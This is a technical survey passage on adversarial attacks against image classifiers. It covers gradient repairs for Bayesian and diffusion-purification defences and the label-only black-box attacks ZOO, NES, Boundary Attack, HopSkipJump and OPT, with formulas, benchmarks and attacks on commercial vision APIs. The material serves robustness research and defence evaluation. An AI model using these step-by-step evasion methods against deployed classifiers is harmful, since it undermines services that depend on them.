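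Däubener and Fischer argue that an attacker can't remove the whole effect of the randomness by averaging over more runs, because the classifier draws new random values when it labels the finished image. This limit matters when each prediction uses only a few draws. If the classifier averages over a very large number of draws, its scores barely change between runs, and an attacker who averages over as many can recover its gradient.

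### Averaging scores, losses or probabilities

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed weights. To classify an image, it samples several sets of weights, computes softmax probabilities with each, and averages them. An attacker therefore has to decide which quantity to average before taking the gradient.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, A is correct, and the network uses three draws. Let $d$ be B's score minus A's in each draw, so that B's probability is $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. The next table shows how much weight each draw's gradient gets.

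| Values of $d$ | Average the scores | Average the losses | Loss of the averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−8, 1, 1) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0%, 50%, 50% | 0%, 50%, 50% |
| (3, −1, −1) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 64%, 18%, 18% | 10%, 45%, 45% |

In the first row, B's averaged probability is 0.49. Raising the second and third differences from 1 to just over 1.1 changes the label to B. A's averaged score is still almost 2 higher than B's, so averaging scores and averaging probabilities produce different label maps as well as different gradients. An attacker who averages the scores puts a third of the effort into changing the first draw, which hardly affects the outcome.

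In the second row, B's averaged probability is again just below one half. Averaging the losses gives most of the weight to the first draw, even though that draw already favours B. The loss of the averaged probabilities puts most of the weight on the other two draws, where a small change would be enough.

Däubener and Fischer warn that averaging the scores distorts the gradient when the model averages probabilities. It still sometimes helps, because the usual gradient can vanish when the softmax is overconfident. In their tests on Fashion-MNIST, averaging the scores strengthened the attack on one random network but not on a Bayesian one. An attacker could avoid both the distortion and the vanishing gradient by maximising $\log \bar p_B - \log \bar p_A$, where $\bar p$ is the averaged probability, and computing the logarithms directly from the scores.

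*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) argues that the expected gradient of a Bayesian network's loss is zero in the limit of large data, which makes such networks provably immune to gradient-based attacks. Its experiments with finite networks also seemed to support the claim. Even if the theorem holds, the decision boundary may still be close to the input, as it was with defensive distillation.

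Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, checked the code behind those experiments and a later paper, and found three errors. The attack averaged the gradients of the losses, large scores made many gradients exactly zero, and the program applied the softmax twice. After they corrected them, the accuracy of one MNIST network under a 40-step attack fell from the reported 97.0% to 2.19%. For a network trained with a different approximation, it fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. They didn't report how much each correction contributed. They accept the theoretical analysis but say it doesn't seem to explain the original experimental results.

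They also trained new Bayesian networks with four methods and found no significant difference in robustness from ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian networks were between 4% and 5.3% accurate under attack, compared with 4.7% for an ordinary network.

### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification combines randomness with a very long calculation. It adds random noise to an image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise is meant to mask the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model is meant to restore a natural image.

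*DiffBreak*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, examined how earlier evaluations had computed gradients through this process. Storing every step takes a lot of memory, so some evaluations approximated the gradient. Others recomputed the steps as needed, a technique called checkpointing that should give the exact gradient. The paper also found errors in the checkpointing code. Rounding sometimes made the time steps differ between the forward and backward passes. Some programs left out part of the path from the image to the loss, and many averaged over too few random runs.

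They first corrected the gradient but still purified each finished image only once when testing it. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a previously reported 62.11% to 48.05% for the defence DiffPure. For GDMP, a version that also uses the original image to guide the denoising, it fell from 24.53% to 19.53%. They tested only 256 images, so a figure near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points.

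A single purification is a noisy test, because purifying the same image again may give a different label. Kassis and colleagues therefore purified each image ten times and used two other measures. The worst-case measure counts the attack as successful if any of the ten labels is wrong, and the second measure uses a majority vote. The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

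| Defence | Gradient | Worst of ten | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Earlier checkpointing | 36.91% | not reported |
| DiffPure | Corrected checkpointing | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Earlier checkpointing | 31.05% | not reported |
| GDMP | Corrected checkpointing | 7.03% | 16.80% |

The earlier checkpointing code was supposed to compute the exact gradient, but it gave weaker attacks than BPDA, which only approximates it. The earlier results came from projected gradient descent and the corrected ones from AutoAttack, so they aren't perfectly comparable. BPDA also did much worse than the corrected gradient, especially under majority voting. A replacement function that works well for rounding can approximate a long random process poorly.

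The worst-case figures come from a strict test of the defence. The attack checks ten purifications after every step and stops at the first misclassification, so it has up to 1,000 chances to succeed over 100 steps. This test is reasonable if an attacker can resubmit the same image many times. Majority voting gives a more stable prediction, and DiffPure still had some robustness when measured that way.

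Kassis and colleagues go further and claim that exact gradients mainly target the diffusion model's "score model" ("score" in the statistical sense) instead of the classifier. They argue that the attack steers the score model into producing images that the classifier mislabels, so purification no longer returns natural images. Their theorem treats the score model's weights as a function of the input, although the attack never changes the weights. It shows that the attacker's gradient passes through the purifier and can influence the purifier's output, which is true of any differentiable preprocessing step. The theorem doesn't measure how much of the attack's success comes from the purifier and how much from the classifier.

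Their low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, reduced accuracy under majority voting to between 0% and 3.13% on every network they tested. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the attack limits a measure of perceived difference instead of the largest pixel change.

MimicDiffusion, a more recent defence, had the largest fall in robust accuracy. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the original only to guide the process. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software doesn't do by default. The original evaluation therefore missed the only path from the input to the scores, and reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues restored that path, they measured 25.78% by majority vote over 128 purifications, and 2.73% when a single wrong label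 counted as a successful attack.

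## The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump: working from labels alone

Most of the repairs in the previous section needed access to the inside of the model. An attacker who can only submit images cannot run a backward pass and must use the outputs to work out how to change the image. With scores, this takes many queries but is otherwise straightforward. Small changes to a correctly classified image rarely change its label, so label-only attacks start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and move it gradually towards the original.

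### Estimating a slope from scores

An attacker with scores can estimate the slope of an objective $f$ in any direction $v$ from one query on each side of the image:

$$\text{slope along } v \approx \frac{f(x+hv) - f(x-hv)}{2h}$$

For the two-pixel classifier at (1, 0.6), let $f = z_B - z_A$. Brightening the second pixel by 0.01 gives $f = -1.17$ and darkening it by 0.01 gives $f = -1.23$, so the estimated slope is 0.06/0.02 = 3, which matches the true slope exactly. Optimisation that uses only function values is called zeroth-order optimisation.

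In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used it to run Carlini and Wagner's attack without access to the network. They replaced each score in the margin objective with the logarithm of the corresponding probability, explaining that this stops one dominant class from swamping the others. The logarithm also makes the new objective equal to the original score margin, as long as no probability rounds to zero.

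An image for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so estimating one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. ZOO avoids this by estimating the slopes for 128 randomly chosen values at a time, which takes 256 queries, and updating those values immediately. It also searches for a small noise pattern, such as 32 × 32 pixels, and enlarges it to fit the image. Later it switches to a finer pattern and concentrates on the regions that have already changed most.

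Even so, the attack needs many queries. In *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran ZOO on Inception-v3. It took 15,631 queries to reach its first success in an untargeted attack and 2.11 million in a targeted one.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies or NES, draws random directions $u_i$ from a Gaussian distribution and queries the image on both sides along each one. For a target class $t$ and $n$ directions, the estimate is

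$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\,p_t(x + \sigma u_i) - p_t(x - \sigma u_i)\,\big]\, u_i$$

Each direction counts in proportion to its own slope. The attack then takes ordinary projected gradient steps, using the sign of $\hat g$.

Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate, or 25 directions, which is very few for an image with 268,203 values. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{25/268{,}203}$, or 0.01, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. But for small $\sigma$ the estimate can't point downhill, because its dot product with the true gradient is an average of squared slopes. (Taking the sign of each entry loses this guarantee.) Many poorly aimed steps were still enough for the method to succeed in 99.2% of 1,000 targeted attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The median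 was 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed for a single full gradient.

Ilyas and colleagues claimed that NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO, but they gave no direct comparison because the two attacks limit different norms of the perturbation. In the later test by Zhao and colleagues, NES had a smaller advantage, needing about a sixtieth of ZOO's queries in targeted attacks and about a third in untargeted ones.

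### The same two queries with labels

If the attacker sees only labels, the two queries on either side of an image return the same answer unless the boundary passes between them. A larger $h$ doesn't help much, because in high dimensions a random direction runs almost parallel to any given boundary. For an image with 3,072 values, a step in a random direction typically moves only 1/55 of its length toward or away from a flat boundary. If the boundary is 0.13 away in the $L_2$ norm, the attacker typically has to travel about 7 to reach it, and half of all directions lead away from it. Brendel and colleagues mention searching along random lines as a naive label-only attack, and note that the changes found this way are very visible and orders of magnitude too large.

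From an image on the boundary, however, about half of small random steps lead to one label and half to the other, so every query is informative.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack in 2017. Unlike most attacks, it starts with a very large change that already fools the classifier and then shrinks that change.

1. Find a misclassified starting image. For an untargeted attack, set every pixel at random until the classifier returns a wrong label. For a targeted attack, use any image that the classifier assigns to the target class.
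2. Take a random step, and adjust it so that the new image is just as far from the original as before.
3. Query the label. If it is correct again, return to the previous image and try another random step.
4. If it is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the original and query again. Keep the new image only if the label is still wrong.
5. Repeat until the steps towards the original become vanishingly small.

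The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a random step, about half of these steps should keep the wrong label. When far fewer do, the attack shortens them, and when half or more do, it lengthens them. It adjusts the step towards the original in the same way.

Progress slows down because the attack has less room to move sideways as it approaches the nearest misclassified image. In the two-pixel classifier, the images at a distance $r$ from (1, 0.6) form a circle, and those labeled B form an arc of it. The arc spans 90 degrees at $r = 0.4$ and 39 degrees at $r = 0.3$, and it shrinks to a single point at the minimum distance of 0.283.

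Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three gradient attacks. One of them, DeepFool, repeatedly estimates the distance to every class's boundary and steps towards the nearest one. For untargeted attacks, the table gives the median squared $L_2$ distance divided by the number of input values.

| Attack | MNIST ($\times 10^{-3}$) | CIFAR-10 ($\times 10^{-6}$) | VGG-19 ($\times 10^{-7}$) | ResNet-50 ($\times 10^{-7}$) | Inception-v3 ($\times 10^{-7}$) |
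|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The last three columns are for ImageNet networks. The Boundary Attack found the smallest changes on CIFAR-10 and came second everywhere else, behind Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST and DeepFool on ImageNet. Its lead on CIFAR-10 was small. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the medians there correspond to $L_2$ distances of about 0.131 for the Boundary Attack, 0.133 for DeepFool and 0.152 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

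These results show that the gradient attacks, which Brendel and colleagues ran with standard settings, did not always find the nearest adversarial example. They can't mean that labels are more informative than gradients, because an attacker with the whole network could run the Boundary Attack too. In targeted attacks, the Boundary Attack's distances were 5% to 32% larger than those of Carlini and Wagner's method across the three networks compared.

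The Boundary Attack also used far more computation. On ResNet-50, DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes per image, and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes. At Google's limit of 1,800 requests a minute, one image would take about 11 hours. But an attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier. In a targeted example, an image that started as a Dalmatian clearly looked like a cat after about 10,000 queries, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

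Brendel and colleagues also attacked two of Clarifai's commercial models, one for brand names and one for celebrities, using only the name each model returned. Some of the changes were as small as those on ImageNet, but most had a mean squared size between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, equivalent to changing each value by about 8 to 25 brightness steps. This left slightly noticeable noise in some images.

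### The Boundary Attack on distilled networks

Defensive distillation shouldn't interfere with this attack, which never uses the scores. Brendel and colleagues tested networks trained with Carlini and Wagner's implementation of the defence. The fast gradient method failed on them, but the Boundary Attack succeeded. With distillation, its median squared distance rose from $3.6 \times 10^{-3}$ to $4.2 \times 10^{-3}$ on MNIST and from $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ on CIFAR-10.

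They called the sizes fairly similar. This is true for MNIST, where the distance itself grew by 8%, but on CIFAR-10 it grew by about 52%. Carlini and Wagner's score-based attack had also needed larger changes there. Since two very different attacks gave similar results, the distilled CIFAR-10 network's boundary was probably somewhat farther away, though still very close. A single pair of networks isn't enough to show that distillation was the cause.

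### A direction from yes-or-no answers

When a random step of the Boundary Attack restores the correct label, the attack discards it and learns nothing about where to go next. But the failed step does contain information, because it shows that the opposite direction is probably better. HopSkipJump, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines the successes and failures into an estimate of a gradient. (This is a different group from the one that developed ZOO.)

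Let $S(x)$ be the highest probability of a wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. The attacker can't see $S$, but the label reveals its sign:

$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S(x) > 0 \text{ (the label is wrong)} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

From an image $x$ on the boundary, the attacker takes $B$ short steps of length $\delta$ in random directions $u_b$ and averages the directions, with each one multiplied by the answer it produced:

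$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

A direction that leads to a wrong label counts positively, and one that leads to the correct label counts as its own opposite.

The next table shows the two-pixel classifier at the boundary point (0.8, 0.8) for the four directions along the axes, with A as the correct class and $\delta = 0.1$.

| Direction $u$ | New image | Label | $\phi$ | $\phi u$ |
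|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.8) | A | −1 | (−1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (0.7, 0.8) | B | +1 | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.9) | B | +1 | (0, 1) |
| (0, −1) | (0.8, 0.7) | A | −1 | (0, 1) |

The average is (−0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as (−3, 3), the gradient of $z_B - z_A$, so four labels are enough to find the direction that previously required scores.

The result is perfect partly because of the choice of example. Steps along the axes show only the sign of each gradient entry, so they would also give (−0.5, 0.5) if the true gradient were (−3, 1). Random directions also recover the relative sizes of the entries. Each direction has a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. On a flat boundary, the label depends only on the sign of the part along the gradient. Multiplying by $\phi$ makes that part positive for every direction, so these parts add up, while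 the perpendicular parts are equally likely to point either way and cancel out on average.

At the original image (1, 0.6), all four labels are A and the average is zero.

Labels can determine the direction of the gradient of $S$ on the boundary because all score functions with the same label map share that direction there. As with the margin, multiplying $S$ by a positive, differentiable function $a(x)$ leaves every label the same but changes the gradient, here to $a \nabla S + S \nabla a$. On the boundary $S$ is zero, so the second term disappears and the gradient changes only in length, remaining perpendicular to the boundary. Away from the boundary, the second term can also change the gradient's direction, so the labels don't determine it there.

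### How accurate the estimate is

Chen and colleagues prove a bound for real boundaries, which are curved. Their Theorem 2 assumes that $x$ lies exactly on the boundary and that the gradient of $S$ is $L$-Lipschitz nearby, which means that it changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. The gradient must also not be zero at $x$. For an image with $d$ values, the expected value of the estimate then satisfies

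$$\cos \angle\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\, \nabla S(x)\big) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{9 L^2 \delta^2 d^2}{8\,\|\nabla S(x)\|_2^2}$$

As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the cosine approaches 1, so the expected direction converges to the correct one. The proof works because curvature can change $S$ by at most $L\delta^2/2$ over a step of length $\delta$. It can therefore reverse the answer only for directions almost parallel to the boundary, and the share of such directions shrinks with $\delta$. Because the bound contains a factor of $d^2$, $\delta$ has to be proportional to $1/d$ to keep the bound useful for larger images.

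The theorem concerns the expected value, so it doesn't give the number of queries that an attacker needs. For a flat boundary, with 3,072 values and 100 labels, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about 0.14. It would be about 0.18 if the attacker could read $S$ itself after each of the same 100 steps. On the boundary, an attacker needs only about $\pi/2$, or 1.6, times as many queries with labels as with scores to estimate a direction equally well.

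The attacker first has to find a point on the boundary, which a computer can only approximate. HopSkipJump uses a binary search, which repeatedly halves the segment between a misclassified image and the original and keeps the half where the label changes. For an $L_2$ attack, it stops once the segment has shrunk by a factor of $d^{3/2}$, which takes 18 queries on CIFAR-10. It then sets $\delta$, the length of its random steps, to the current distance from the original divided by $d$. This is just enough to cross the gap that the search may have left, because a random step gets only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length closer to the boundary. With a much smaller $\delta$, the steps would all get the same label, and a much larger one would make the boundary's curvature more of a problem.

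If the image is still slightly off the boundary, one answer is more common than the other. HopSkipJump subtracts the average answer from every $\phi$ before combining them, which reduces the random error in that case.

### HopSkipJump step by step

Suppose the attack on the two-pixel classifier starts from (0.2, 0.9), which has the label B. The binary search towards the original image (1, 0.6) ends at about (0.709, 0.709), which is 0.311 from the original. With enough random directions, the gradient estimate at that point points along (−1, 1).

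The attack now steps in that direction, away from the correct class. In round $t$ the step length starts at the current distance divided by $\sqrt{t}$, and the attack halves it until the new image has a wrong label. The first step reaches (0.489, 0.929). A second binary search towards the original ends at (0.757, 0.757), where the distance is 0.289. After another round it is 0.285, close to the minimum of 0.283. Moving deeper into class B before each search lets the attack return to the boundary at a point closer to the original.

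For an $L_\infty$ attack, HopSkipJump uses the sign of the estimated gradient and moves back toward the original by clipping instead of following a straight line. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the attacker knows the true gradient and there are only two classes, the $L_2$ version converges to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. This point may be only a local minimum of the distance to the original.

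### Measured query savings

The next table shows the median $L_2$ distance that each attack reached after a given number of queries to a ResNet.

| Dataset and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
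| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

In all four comparisons, HopSkipJump got closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. On CIFAR-10, its targeted version needed between 5,000 and 10,000 queries to match the average distance of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner's attack reaches with full access to the network, though the two figures come from different networks. On ImageNet, the targeted version's median distance after 20,000 queries was more than ten times the 0.96 that Carlini and Wagner's attack reaches.

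The advantage is less certain with very few queries. In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021) allowed each attack 1,000 queries on ImageNet. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump found an adversarial example within an $L_2$ distance of 10 for 14.8% of images, and the Boundary Attack for 15.4%. On two other networks, the attacks were also within about 2 percentage points of each other at every distance tested. These results are hard to reconcile with the table above, where HopSkipJump's median distance after 1,000 queries was 9.75, meaning about half the images were within a distance of 10. Shukla and colleagues didn't discuss the discrepancy. The two experiments used different images and may have used different settings.

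HopSkipJump can complete only about five rounds in 1,000 queries, which leaves it little room to improve. It uses 100 queries for its estimate in the first round and $100\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$.

Shukla and colleagues' own attack succeeded on 37.2% of ResNet-50 images at the same distance, with an average of 64 queries per success. It searches only smooth patterns with fewer than a thousand adjustable numbers, and doesn't estimate a slope. It chooses which pattern to try next by Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the objective, in this case whether the label has changed. Every query returns the same value until the attack succeeds, so the model can only steer the search away from places already tried. The choice of patterns probably explains much of the attack's success. At a distance of 20, smooth patterns succeeded on 66.7% of images and random ones on 33.3%.

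### Defences without useful gradients

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on several MNIST defences. Against a distilled network, with perturbations limited to an $L_\infty$ size of 0.3, it succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Distillation had little effect on the number of queries the attack needed.

The HopSkipJump paper also tests attacks on a random forest that first turns every pixel black or white. This model has no gradient anywhere, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply, but its labels still change at a boundary. When the cut-off between black and white was 0.1, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within an $L_2$ distance of 3 for about 96% of images, using 1,000 queries. A cut-off of 0.5 made the model more robust, because most MNIST pixels are almost fully dark or bright and need a large change to cross it. HopSkipJump then took 3,000 queries to reach a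 median distance of 3, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000 queries.

Random defences caused more trouble. One defence labels an image by majority vote over random points around it, so the same image near the boundary can get different labels on different queries. This causes errors in a binary search, and Chen and colleagues had to stop the search earlier to keep the attack stable. The attack still succeeded on 82% of images with 2,000 queries at the $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3.

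On an adversarially trained network, by contrast, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, and an iterative gradient attack with full access to the network succeeded on 7.4%. These low rates suggest that this network's boundary really is further from the images.

### A label averaged over noise

HopSkipJump's estimate is an example of a more general method. Although the label jumps at the boundary, its average over random noise changes gradually:

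$$\bar\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\phi(x + \mu u)\big]$$

Here $u$ is random noise and $\mu$ sets its size. Moving the image a little towards the boundary puts slightly more noisy copies on the other side, so the average rises slightly. The average therefore has a slope that an attacker can follow, even though each answer is +1 or −1.

Zhao and colleagues use this average as the objective of a label-only attack. They justify it with a general fact about convolution, the operation that averages one function over the distribution of another. The result is at least as smooth as the smoother of the two functions, so Gaussian noise makes the average perfectly smooth. They also use noise spread uniformly over a ball, but its density jumps at the edge of the ball, so the same fact doesn't establish that the average is smooth. Averaging over a ball still removes the jumps in the label, though it can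 leave corners.

For the ball, a standard identity connects the average to HopSkipJump. If $v$ is uniform in the ball of radius 1 and $u$ is uniform on its surface, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_v\big[\phi(x + \delta v)\big] = \frac{d}{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[\phi(x+\delta u)\,u\big]$$

The right-hand side is HopSkipJump's expected estimate multiplied by a constant. The attack therefore follows a sample estimate of the exact gradient of a smoothed label.

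Smoothing gives the label a gradient everywhere, but far from the boundary that gradient is tiny. Suppose the attacker adds Gaussian noise to both pixels of the image (1, 0.6), ignoring the limits on brightness. With a standard deviation of 0.2, 7.9% of the noisy copies get the label B. With 0.1, the share is 0.23%, so the attacker sees one B in about 430 queries. With 0.05, the share is less than one in 100 million. The attacker loses the signal much as with the saturated softmax of a distilled network, but because of limited sampling rather than limited precision. More noise strengthens the signal but blurs any detail in the boundary smaller than the noise. Starting at the boundary avoids this tradeoff, because about half the noisy copies there get each label, however small the noise.

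Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing probability with a proxy score, computed by averaging labels over noisy copies of the image. The score measures how robust the target label is to random changes of up to 0.001 per value. If a service returns a ranked list of $k$ labels, a noisy copy adds more to the score when the target ranks higher. If it returns only the top label, the score depends on the share of copies that keep the target label. With such small noise, the score is informative only very close to the boundary, so the attack starts from an image of the target class. It then alternates between moving the image towards the original, stopping before the target label disappears, and using NES to raise the proxy score.

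This method averages twice. It uses 50 queries for each proxy score and 50 proxy scores for each NES estimate, so each gradient takes 2,500 queries. HopSkipJump removes the inner average by using only one label for each direction.

### The price of losing the scores

Ilyas and colleagues measured targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with three kinds of output, using the same $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05 each time.

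| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All the probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The second attack also starts from an image of the target class, because the attacker can't see the target's probability until it is the highest. Ilyas and colleagues used this attack on Google's image-recognition service, which returned unexplained confidence scores for a few labels. With a budget of 0.1, they got it to label a photograph of skiers "dog" with 91% confidence.

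The label-only attack needed more than 230 times as many queries as the attack that used all the probabilities. One commercial service charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the label-only attack would cost about $6,500 and the other about $22.

Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of one attack, one using scores and the other only labels. The label version took about 15 times as many queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet about 13 times as many in untargeted attacks and 95 times as many in targeted ones. These ratios are only a rough guide because the two counts end at different points. Queries for the score version are counted until it first succeeds. The label version starts from an image that already succeeds, so its queries are counted until the change to the original image is as small as a chosen reference attack's.

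All these ratios are far above the factor of 1.6 for estimating a direction at the boundary, so poorer estimates can account for only a small part of the extra queries. A score-based attack starts at the original image and can stop once the label changes. A label-only attack usually starts with a completely different image and has to remove nearly all of the difference, repeatedly returning to the boundary. It has the furthest to go in a targeted attack on ImageNet, which fits the results. The double averaging in the attack by Ilyas and colleagues also adds queries.

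Because these attacks must stay near the boundary, Chen and colleagues suggest that a service could limit queries there, or return "unknown" when its confidence is low, which would put a wide strip of "unknown" between the classes. They also note that a service might treat many nearly identical images as fraud. These measures would hinder an attack through the service, but they wouldn't move adversarial examples any further from the original images or stop an attacker who transfers examples from another network.

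## Distance to the boundary as a substitute score

HopSkipJump gets a slope by averaging labels over many random steps. The OPT attack, introduced in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018), instead measures how far the attacker must travel in a given direction before the label changes. This distance varies gradually with the direction, and the attacker looks for the direction where it is shortest.

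For a direction $\theta$, the distance is

$$g(\theta) = \inf\left\{\lambda > 0 : C\left(x + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}\right) \neq y\right\}$$

where inf means the lower limit of the distances at which the label is wrong. A targeted attack replaces the condition with $C(\cdot) = t$. If no point on the ray has a suitable label, $g$ is infinite.

In the two-pixel classifier, with the image (1, 0.6) and the correct label A, the distances along five rays are:

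| Direction | Where the ray crosses the boundary | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.283 |
| (−1, 0.5) | (0.73, 0.73) | 0.298 |
| (−1, 0) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| (−1, −0.5) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.894 |
| (−1, −1) | never | infinite |

The smallest value of $g$ is the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Unlike the label, $g$ usually changes when the ray turns slightly, so the attacker can tell which way to turn it.

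### Where the distance is smooth and where it jumps

The hidden scores explain why $g$ is usually continuous. The margin is zero where the ray crosses the boundary, so $g(\theta)$ is a solution of the equation $m(\theta, \lambda) = 0$, where $m(\theta, \lambda)$ is the margin at distance $\lambda$ along the ray. If the margin is differentiable there and is still changing along the ray, the implicit function theorem gives

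$$\nabla g(\theta) = -\frac{\nabla_\theta\, m(\theta, \lambda)}{\partial m / \partial \lambda} \quad \text{at } \lambda = g(\theta)$$

The gradient of $g$ is therefore parallel to a gradient of the margin, though the attacker never sees the margin. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, use this relation to borrow gradients from other networks. (This is a different group from the one that developed the cosine attack.)

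The formula fails when the denominator is zero, which happens when a ray only grazes the boundary. Suppose class B has a small round region of radius 0.1 centred at distance 1 from the image, and the next wrong region is at distance 3. Then $g$ jumps from about 0.995 for a ray that just touches the small region to 3 for a ray that just misses it. It also jumps in the two-pixel example. As the ray turns towards the black corner, $g$ rises to about 1.17 and then becomes infinite, because the ray leaves the square before reaching the diagonal. Where the nearest wrong class changes, $g$ is continuous but has a kink.

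Cheng and colleagues plotted $g$ for a small neural network and for a set of boosted decision trees, and found it continuous in both cases. But $g$ isn't continuous for all trees, because their boundaries consist of flat faces, and $g$ can jump where a face lies along a ray. The convergence proof for OPT assumes that the gradient of $g$ changes at a limited rate, which rules out both jumps and kinks. Under that assumption, the number of iterations needed to bring the average squared gradient below $\delta^2$ grows at most in proportion to $d/\delta^2$ for an image with $d$ values. A direction with a small gradient may still be only a local minimum of the distance.

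### Measuring distances with labels

OPT starts with a ray towards an image from another class, so the ray is certain to cross a boundary. It tests evenly spaced points along the ray until the label changes, then narrows the interval between the last two points by binary search. For each later measurement, it starts from the previous distance, moves in or out by 1% at a time until the label changes, and searches that last step. The evenly spaced points can miss a thin region where the label is wrong, which makes the measured distance too large.

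To estimate the gradient, the attack adds a small random vector $u$ to $\theta$ and measures $g$ again:

$$\hat g = \frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\, u$$

Cheng and colleagues used $\beta = 0.005$ and averaged 20 such estimates. Changing the direction from (−1, 0) to (−1, 0.005) lowers $g$ from 0.4 to 0.398, so the estimated slope is about −0.4. To detect a change of 0.002, the attacker must measure both distances much more precisely than that, and each extra binary digit of precision takes another query.

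The next table gives mean $L_2$ distances for untargeted attacks on 100 images per dataset, with the mean number of queries in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.109 (143,000) | 0.150 (220,000) | 3.77 (261,000) |
| OPT | 1.011 (126,000) | 0.145 (134,000) | 3.11 (237,000) |
| Carlini–Wagner, white-box | 0.992 | 0.101 | 1.94 |

OPT found smaller changes than the Boundary Attack with fewer queries on all three datasets. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, however, the Boundary Attack had a smaller mean distance after about 140,000 queries (0.221 compared with 0.237).

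The last row also qualifies the 2017 result in which the Boundary Attack did better than Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on CIFAR-10. Cheng and colleagues explain that the earlier comparison used a single constant $c$. When they searched for the best $c$ for each image, the white-box attack found changes about 30% smaller than OPT's.

OPT needs no gradient from the classifier, so Cheng and colleagues also ran it on boosted trees that classified 98.09% of MNIST digits correctly. The mean distance was 0.61 after about 5,000 queries and 0.55 after 32,000. Kantchelian and colleagues had already shown in 2015, with access to the trees themselves, that such models are vulnerable, although Cheng and colleagues wrote that they were the first to show it.

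### One query per slope

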